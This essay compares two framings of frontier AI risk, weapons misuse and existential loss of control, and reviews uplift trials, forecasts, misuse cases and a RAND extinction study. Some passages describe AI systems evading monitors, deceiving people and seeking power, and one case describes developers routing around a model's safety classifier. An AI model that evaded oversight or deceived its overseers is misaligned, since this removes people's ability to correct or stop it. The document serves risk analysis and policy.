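# Frontier AI Risk as a Weapons Threat or an Existential Threat

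## What the two framings claim

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, companies and researchers describe the worst these models could do in two main ways. One is based on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In this CBRN framing, the worst case is that a malicious person uses AI to kill a great many people. In the existential-risk framing, it is that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects, usually because people have lost control of the AI systems.

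Plenty of people hold both views, and official documents tend to list both dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Delegates at the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park discussed misuse by non-state actors separately from "rogue AI", according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The distinction matters for policy because a measure against one danger may do nothing about the other. Making a chatbot refuse every question about anthrax, for example, would not prevent an AI agent from breaking out of its test environment.

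### The basic terms

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how large the harm is. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathway modeling", because "threat modeling" implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one. This is a reasonable concern, since analysts who start by looking for an attacker will quickly think of terrorists but may never consider a malfunctioning AI system.

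Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. It can happen even when nothing is wrong with the system. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological misuse as a case of harm without misalignment.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. Under it, systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Even that need not end in extinction. An agent that hacks a few companies before an engineer shuts it down has not caused a loss of control under the stricter definition,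 but it may have under the looser one if the engineer could not readily stop it.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with other available tools. A chatbot that only repeats what any search engine would find therefore provides no uplift, however alarming the transcript looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that results depend on the task, the users, the model and the baseline. How large the uplift appears also depends on how it is reported. If a student would complete a step one time in a thousand with a search engine and one time in a hundred with a model, the uplift could be reported as a tenfold increase or as an increase of 0.9 percentage points.

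The risk also depends on whom AI helps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes non-experts, who might become able to make existing weapons, from experts, who might make novel ones. Helping non-experts would increase the number of attackers, while helping experts could make attacks worse.

The terms for the scale of harm are less consistent. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* compares Ord's definition with one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2012, which covers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and any permanent and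 drastic loss of that life's potential to develop well.

Bostrom chose "intelligent life" over *Homo sapiens* because people could change themselves so much that biologists would no longer call them human, and that need not be a disaster. Ord takes a similar view and extends it to digital successors. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, he said he would count artificial beings as heirs if they could fulfil humanity's potential, but would not count a successor of little value. On his definition, then, replacement by AI is an existential catastrophe only if the replacement is a bad one.

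American law defines existential risk more narrowly. In 2022, Congress defined it in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* as only the potential for human extinction. A permanent AI dictatorship that left humanity alive would not meet that definition, but it would presumably count as a "global catastrophic risk" under the same law, a term that covers events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

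Outside that statute, global catastrophic risk has no agreed threshold, as the academic review *Extinction of the human species* notes. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. Ord mentioned a definition under which at least 10% of everyone alive must die, which today would be more than 800 million people. The Black Death may have met that threshold, but the 1918 influenza, which killed a few percent of the world's population, did not.

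### Three comparisons with weapons

People who compare AI with CBRN weapons can mean quite different things, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

People who call frontier AI a weapons threat may mean that it helps someone make a weapon, such as a pathogen or a nerve agent. The AI's role is then to provide knowledge and guidance, as a textbook or lab supervisor would. This is a claim about uplift, so researchers can test it by measuring how much the AI improves someone's ability to make the weapon.

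People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean that AI is itself powerful enough to threaten everyone, whoever holds it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, leaned this way in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he asked for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". But the likeness is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, points out that nuclear technology began inside government and few actors controlled it, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which private firms play a large part.

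Or they may mean that governments and companies should manage AI by rules borrowed from weapons control or laboratory biosafety, such as international inspection or graded safety levels. Someone can support such rules without accepting either of the other claims. For example, a person who fears an AI takeover but isn't worried about nerve gas could still want data centres inspected.

Someone can also be quite sure that chatbots help terrorists and still prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences, for example with better vaccines, so that a dangerous capability does less harm if it spreads. People in the weapons-control tradition tend to favour nonproliferation, which means trying to stop the capability from spreading at all. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that tools such as export controls carry over well to AI, because AI risks arise from interactions among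 capabilities, institutions and infrastructure rather than from a discrete technology. That is a fair objection to copying a whole arms-control regime, but a weaker one to borrowing a single tool from it.

### How each catastrophe would come about

The misuse chain begins with someone who wants to cause mass casualties and gains access to a capable model. The model has to help with a step that would otherwise have defeated the attempt. The attacker still needs the pathogen or precursor chemicals and the equipment to work with them, and must then release the agent in a way that reaches many people.

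All of these steps have to succeed, so defenders have many places to intervene. Police and intelligence services can look for the actor. AI companies can check their customers' identities, watch for malicious use and guard their models against theft, all of which Chin lists as measures against intentional harm. They can also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders. After a release, disease surveillance and vaccines can limit the damage. Only access and uplift involve AI, so much of the defence against AI-assisted bioterrorism would be the same as for any other bioterrorism.

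The access step is the fragile one because customer checks cannot restrict who uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify it. Nobody can withdraw such a model after discovering a dangerous capability, which CSIS gives as a reason for the scepticism about open models at Bletchley.

Chin's historical example is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, harvest, dry and store highly purified spores. The fear is that AI will make this kind of knowledge easier to get. Chin wrote a year ago, in September 2025, that there had been no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to a bioweapon, so the main concern was that they would help people follow known ones.

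The loss-of-control chain does not require a person who intends harm. It starts with a system capable of great damage. The system is misaligned, so it pursues something its developers did not intend. It gets an opportunity to act, such as through internet access or control over other machines. People fail to correct it because they notice too late or it evades their attempts. The harm then becomes irreversible. For the capability step, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the ability to evade oversight and to carry out long-term plans.

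The usual argument for expecting an AI system to seize power rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different goals. Together they imply that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would tend to seek power whatever its original goal.

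People who make this argument hold that catastrophe is the default, but Chin observes that they rarely spell out the physical steps that would lead to it. To describe a pathway, Chin has to use a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. This is a gap in the evidence. The argument's supporters are less troubled by it than one might expect, because they mostly want to prevent superintelligence or align it, and in either case the last steps would never happen.

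People can interrupt this chain at several points. In Chin's example, developers halt when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Developers can also test for misalignment and try to train it out. They can limit an agent's permissions, isolate it from the internet, monitor what it does, and keep a reliable way to shut it down. Hospitals and power companies can keep manual fallbacks.

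These defences depend on each other more than defences against misuse mostly do. A DNA supplier's screening works whether or not the chatbot refused. But a system capable enough to take over critical infrastructure is probably also capable enough to get past its monitors, so the capability that makes it dangerous also weakens the later defences. This is why people who hold the existential-risk framing prefer to act on development itself. Ord's argument supports the same preference, since he holds that existential risks allow no second chances and so call for "foresight rather than trial and error". After a small chemical attack, by contrast, a government can investigate and tighten the rules.

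What Chin calls gradual loss of control fits this chain badly. In this scenario, AI displaces human labour across the economy until people can no longer support themselves and lose their autonomy. No single system has to misbehave or escape. Shutdown switches are little use against it, and Chin suggests measures that address how society absorbs AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

### Cause and scale

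"CBRN" refers to a means of killing and "existential" to how much is lost, so a single event can fit both framings.

| Example | Cause | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted engineered pandemic | Misuse | From a failed outbreak to a global catastrophe; extinction at the far extreme |
| AI agent that disables a hospital network | Loss of control if it acted against its operators' intentions and they could not readily stop it; misuse if an attacker directed it | Local, though patients may die |
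| AI takeover | Loss of control | Existential if permanent and bad, even if nobody dies |

The pandemic belongs to the CBRN framing by its cause, but that cause doesn't limit how many people could die. The hospital case fits neither framing well. If no person wanted the outage, its cause is the kind that the existential-risk framing warns about, but its scale is far from existential. The case is still serious, though it shouldn't be counted as a small extinction. A takeover matches the existential-risk framing in both cause and scale, at least by Ord's definition.

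The same weapon can fit either framing. In Chin's fictional takeover, the AI kills people with a pathogen, as a terrorist might. Chin also classifies risks along seven dimensions, none of which measures the size of the harm. CBRN misuse and sudden loss of control match on five of them and differ on intent and on whether the source is a human or an AI.

Evidence about how AI could cause harm is therefore not evidence about how severe that harm could be, or vice versa. A trial in which a chatbot helps novices grow a virus is evidence about the cause, but it doesn't show whether any outbreak could threaten the human species. Similarly, an agent's escape from a test environment is evidence that control can fail, but it doesn't show how bad such failures can get.

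### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to rank among the world's priorities, together with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the short statement was meant to open up discussion.

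The sentence is about priority. It is not a claim that AI would kill people the way a virus or a bomb does, or that the three dangers are equally large. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he calls the matter unclear. Someone who shares that guess could sign the sentence without contradiction.

The Center's press release went further than the sentence. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks cited successful cooperation on nuclear risk as a precedent for AI.

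The statement also doesn't specify a cause. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks described "numerous pathways" to disaster in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, including AI-made bioweapons. Someone afraid of terrorists and someone afraid of an AI takeover could both have signed. The statement is good evidence that prominent people took extinction from AI seriously in 2023, but it gives little support to any particular threat model.

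### Questions to ask of each case

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask anyone who proposes a measure who or what the relevant actor is, what evidence supports the worry, which kind of risk it is, and what would change the proposer's mind. Similar questions apply to experiments, incidents, company policies and laws.

The two framings can be compared by the threat model each rests on, with cause and scale described separately. They can also be compared by the evidence for that model, which may be a trial, an incident, a forecast, or an argument from first principles.

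The two framings can also be compared by the measures they support. Many policies use a capability threshold, a level of measured or judged ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Others use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal or policy duties apply. Some call for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity.

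The two framings differ on which measures they rule out. If the danger is a terrorist with a capable model, publishing the model's parameters is very hard to defend, but using it inside the company under guard may be fine. That internal use could itself start the catastrophe if the danger is a misaligned system.

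## Trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

The CBRN framing depends heavily on whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would help would-be attackers much. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use stand-ins such as harmless laboratory work, exam questions about virology, and written attack plans that experts grade. The results vary a great deal depending on which stand-in they use.

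### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund it and advised on parts of the design but had no authority over the design.

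The researchers recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, and worked alone on five tasks. Three of these made up the core sequence, which modeled how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff taught the participants to work safely but gave them no technical help.

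The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. The trial therefore tested what the models could contribute, including help the companies would normally block. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favourable one afterwards.

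Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The models seem to have been good at getting people started, but they were worse at telling people which materials to order and often gave wrong answers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

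### Why the null result is weak evidence

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work was much harder than they expected, so the main comparison was based on the nine people who succeeded.

If AI had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the AI group would have been expected to finish, given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

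Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and found an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The estimate also applies to a single laboratory task. It doesn't measure how much AI would raise the chance of making a virus from start to finish, let alone of carrying out an attack.

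The trial suggests that the chatbots of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little but did not give them a virologist's skills. It is poor evidence that the chatbots made no difference. It also offers little reassurance about what novices can do without chatbots, since five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core sequence in eight weeks using only the internet.

The work was also easier than an attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and an attacker could take longer than the eight weeks they had. Many participants in the AI group also made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. However, those who used the models more did no better at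 cell culture.

### What older models can say about newer ones

These results are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

A trial that finds little uplift from the models of 2025 does not show that later models also give little. If a trial had found large uplift, it would be reasonable to assume that the models of 2026 give at least as much, because models rarely become less capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly stated in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give this assurance for its current models.

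The way people use AI has also changed since the 2025 trial, in which participants mostly asked chatbots questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that evaluators miss when they test either one alone.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters to predict the trial's result before it came out. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median guess was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, although the differences between the groups could be noise. After learning the real result, the forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7%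 of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. They may have overcorrected. Only repeating the trial would settle that, and a repeat would be one of the more useful things a government or AI company could pay for.

### Tests on a computer

AI looks far more impressive in written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the non-profit SecureBio, which has 279 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the correct ones. Experts with internet access but no AI scored about 22%. In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to well above it within a year.

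The test measures knowledge, though, not the ability to carry out an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another AI model, makes this point and adds that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. A model could get full marks and still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can access this knowledge. They gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some with several language models and some with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. AI helped on every set except one, for which the researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper.

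Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that number is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound bigger than it is. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, but only 57 people took part. Ten of them, who had no science background, answered the written questions, and most of the other 47 did one programming task each.

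They also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work. This seems too strong, because a well-designed safeguard may have no reason to refuse questions from a test that leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the Virology Capabilities Test does.

Both trials used models from about the same period, so better AI can't be the reason one found a large effect and the other didn't. A more likely reason is that with a written question, someone with expertise has already worked out what to ask, while a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Even on the computer tasks, models working alone often outscored novices using the same models, which suggests that the novices didn't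 make full use of the help.

### Attack plans on paper

A third approach is to have people write attack plans and ask experts how likely the plans are to work. In January 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 the same month found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

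*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reported a much larger study, in which a team mostly from Amazon tested a model before its release. The 527 participants knew a little science but were not experts. Each played a fictional attacker with a small budget and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some used the model from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without it and then used it to improve the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

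Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand that uplift would count as "material" only if the model improved a score by at least 10% of its range, the difference was statistically significant, and both held for new plans as well as revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types, and the experts put the chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties as low as 2.6%.

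This is a demanding standard, so a model can fall short of it and still help. For example, AI improved some practical aspects of existing chemical plans, but not of plans written from scratch. The scores are also opinions about plans that nobody carried out or ever could. Even so, the result gives some reason not to treat "CBRN" as a single danger. Policy discussion concentrates on biology, presumably because pathogens can spread, unlike radioactive material, but this study found the least uplift in biology.

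After the tests, Amazon trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model then no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon's own staff and a contractor made that judgement, so outside confirmation would be useful.

### From uplift to expected deaths

No experiment can measure how much AI's help would raise the chance of an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to guess. The largest attempt is Williams, Righetti and colleagues' *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's summary memo, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

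The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the chance was 1.25%. The 1.25% fell to 0.4% if governments and companies then adopted two protections. Frontier models would be kept proprietary and guarded against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen their customers and orders.

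Expected deaths equal these probabilities multiplied by the number of people an epidemic would kill. The forecast covers epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so using 100,000 gives a minimum.

| Scenario | Chance in one year | Expected deaths, at 100,000 per epidemic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
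| The same, with both protections | 0.4% | 400 |

AI that matches the top virologists therefore adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 950, and the protections prevent 850 of them. These are averages, and no actual year would match them. Even when the annual chance of an epidemic is 1.5%, by far the most likely outcome in any year is that none happens. If one does, at least 100,000 people die. If the average epidemic killed a million people, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger, and AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year instead of 1,200.

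Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, though the match is partly due to the choice of a round million here. The model covers only lone attackers and very small groups, and assumes AI that helps an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and can also help plan the attack. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody adds protections. But the 90% interval for expected deaths with such AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Because that range is so wide, the model is more useful for identifying which assumptions people disagree about than for setting policy by its central estimate.

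OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team of virologists by April 2025, before the forecast came out, although most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. Taken at face value, their answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their own group, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after the laboratory trial. This is a further reason for caution, although the comparison isn't clean because the groups and questions differed somewhat. The earlier experts may have assumed that any AI able to match top virologists on a test would be far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

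The later forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. Their estimates covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so only part of the risk comes from terrorists.

These sources are less independent than they look. Righetti is an author of the laboratory trial, the 2025 forecast and the lone-attacker model, and Williams worked on both of the institute's surveys. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that agreement among the sources shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

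### Anthropic's five cases

Trials with volunteers and forecasts can't show whether anyone is actually trying to use AI to make biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of customers who had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The company believed it was the first to make such evidence public.

The first involved a platform that gave researchers access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. One request was for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, to be carried out by a military institute. Such research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Claude's safety classifier blocked the request. The platform's developers then built a system that sent refused questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the developers, but they returned within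 days.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models pushed this person onto its weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had the much more capable Opus 5 write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned research on venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of it through because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

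Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, goes further, even with the word "possible". In the article, Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read Anthropic's report before publication, calls the findings "chilling".

How alarming the cases look depends partly on whether one reads them as a security expert or as a virologist. A security expert will notice the military institute, the state funding and the false locations. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic also cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, in which most scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. On this view, a researcher's innocent explanation is weak evidence that the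 work is harmless, even if the researcher believes it.

A virologist could answer that much of this looks like ordinary research. Learning how bird flu adapts to mammals helps people recognise a dangerous strain early, as Anthropic accepts. Hiding one's location is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers in those countries couldn't have used Claude without doing so. Since Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and the research techniques, outside virologists can't check its judgement. A sweep of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

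The virologist's point about intent is a good one. But the cases do show that trained scientists with state support want these models enough to evade controls, and that Claude can save them time. Most of the trials were designed around a different threat, in which AI helps a novice. A state laboratory already has the equipment and the hands-on skill. Evidence that novices gain little is therefore almost no help in estimating what such a laboratory could gain.

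### Are materials and skill the real limits?

Sceptics have long argued that bioterrorism is limited by the need for materials and practical skill, and by how few people want to attempt it, rather than by a lack of information. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. If expertise were enough, there should have been more attacks.

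The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how an attack can fail even when the attackers have money, people and motivation. In 1995 the cult made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, but it could have killed far more if the cult had released the sarin more effectively.

The usual reply is that expertise and the wish to kill thousands of people are both uncommon and rarely occur in the same person, so AI could matter by giving some of the expertise to people who already have the wish. The 10,000 new PhDs are reassuring about the character of biologists but are weak evidence of what an angry novice would do with a biologist's knowledge. Both sides can also cite Aum. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, and most evaluations of AI concentrate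 on the laboratory. AI agents are already fairly good at planning and logistics.

Practical skill may also matter less in future. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that automated platforms and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

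The objection is stronger on materials, because the researchers supplied everything and so the trial didn't test whether participants could obtain them. A chatbot may explain what to buy, but it can't make a supplier ship it. For now the sceptics seem right that information is only one of several barriers, and the laboratory results fit their view better than the exam scores do. This is a reason to put protections at the other barriers too, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect on the total risk.

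### Which measures the evidence favours

Screening orders for synthetic DNA probably has the strongest case. A supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous sequence. Screening doesn't depend on a chatbot refusing to help, so it is worth doing even if uplift turns out to be small. In 2017 scientists rebuilt the horsepox virus, which is harmless to people but related to smallpox, from DNA they had ordered commercially. Suppliers ought to examine orders like that more closely. If screening is voluntary, an attacker can use a supplier that doesn't screen, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a legal requirement. Screening is less useful against a state laboratory that can make its own DNA or already holds the virus.

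Safeguards on models are also worth having, mainly against novices. In Anthropic's bird flu case, they restricted a determined researcher to weaker models. But the chikungunya case shows that one company can do little alone when the customers it refuses can go to a competitor. They could also turn to an open-weight model, and the 0.4% estimate from the institute's forecasters assumes that frontier models stay proprietary. It is also hard to design a classifier that blocks a trained scientist's dangerous project without blocking a great deal of useful medical work. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This seems sensible for the most dangerous subjects, although it lets the company decide which laboratories to trust and could shut out honest researchers in countries it doesn't serve.

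The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is what the median expert expected from the two protections together, not a measurement of how well they work. The figures don't show how much each one contributes.

Pandemic defences can limit the harm from biological attacks that other safeguards fail to prevent. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that public health systems often identify an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, and recommends tools such as wastewater monitoring and genetic surveillance to detect outbreaks sooner. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also asks governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out. Better detection and faster vaccines would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so they would be worth funding even if no terrorist ever used AI. They would do little against radiological weapons, the only area where Gupta and colleagues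 found material uplift.

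## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

The biosecurity forecasts concern epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, or about one in every 83,000 people alive. Killing everyone would be much harder. In 2025, a three-person team at RAND studied whether AI could do it.

Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May of that year. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the team, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A scenario didn't count if anyone survived to carry on the species.

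This method is attractive because it specifies physical steps. As Chin observed, people who expect an AI takeover rarely spell those out. RAND's team specified them for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and heat

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its launch decisions. An AI could deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or with falsified technical data. An AI could also break into the control systems.

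Vermeer's team then found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer still says that such a launch would be cataclysmic.

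Pathogens are harder to dismiss. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably get close to 100%, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. In the report, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer goes a little further in his article and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

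Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The obstacle is that someone would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale while hiding their purpose, production and effects from everyone who might intervene. The RAND team calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

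The threat that RAND most firmly concluded could cause extinction is also the one in which AI has the least obvious role. It isn't a CBRN weapon in the usual sense, because the greenhouse gases would kill by heating the planet rather than by poisoning people.

Each of the three verdicts covers one method alone, and RAND accepts that a capable adversary might combine methods. A less lethal pathogen might be enough to cause extinction if nuclear strikes followed on the surviving towns. A small group of survivors might also die out in a later natural disaster that a larger population would have withstood. The finding that nuclear war can't cause extinction therefore applies only to nuclear war by itself.

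### What an AI would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped.
4. The ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

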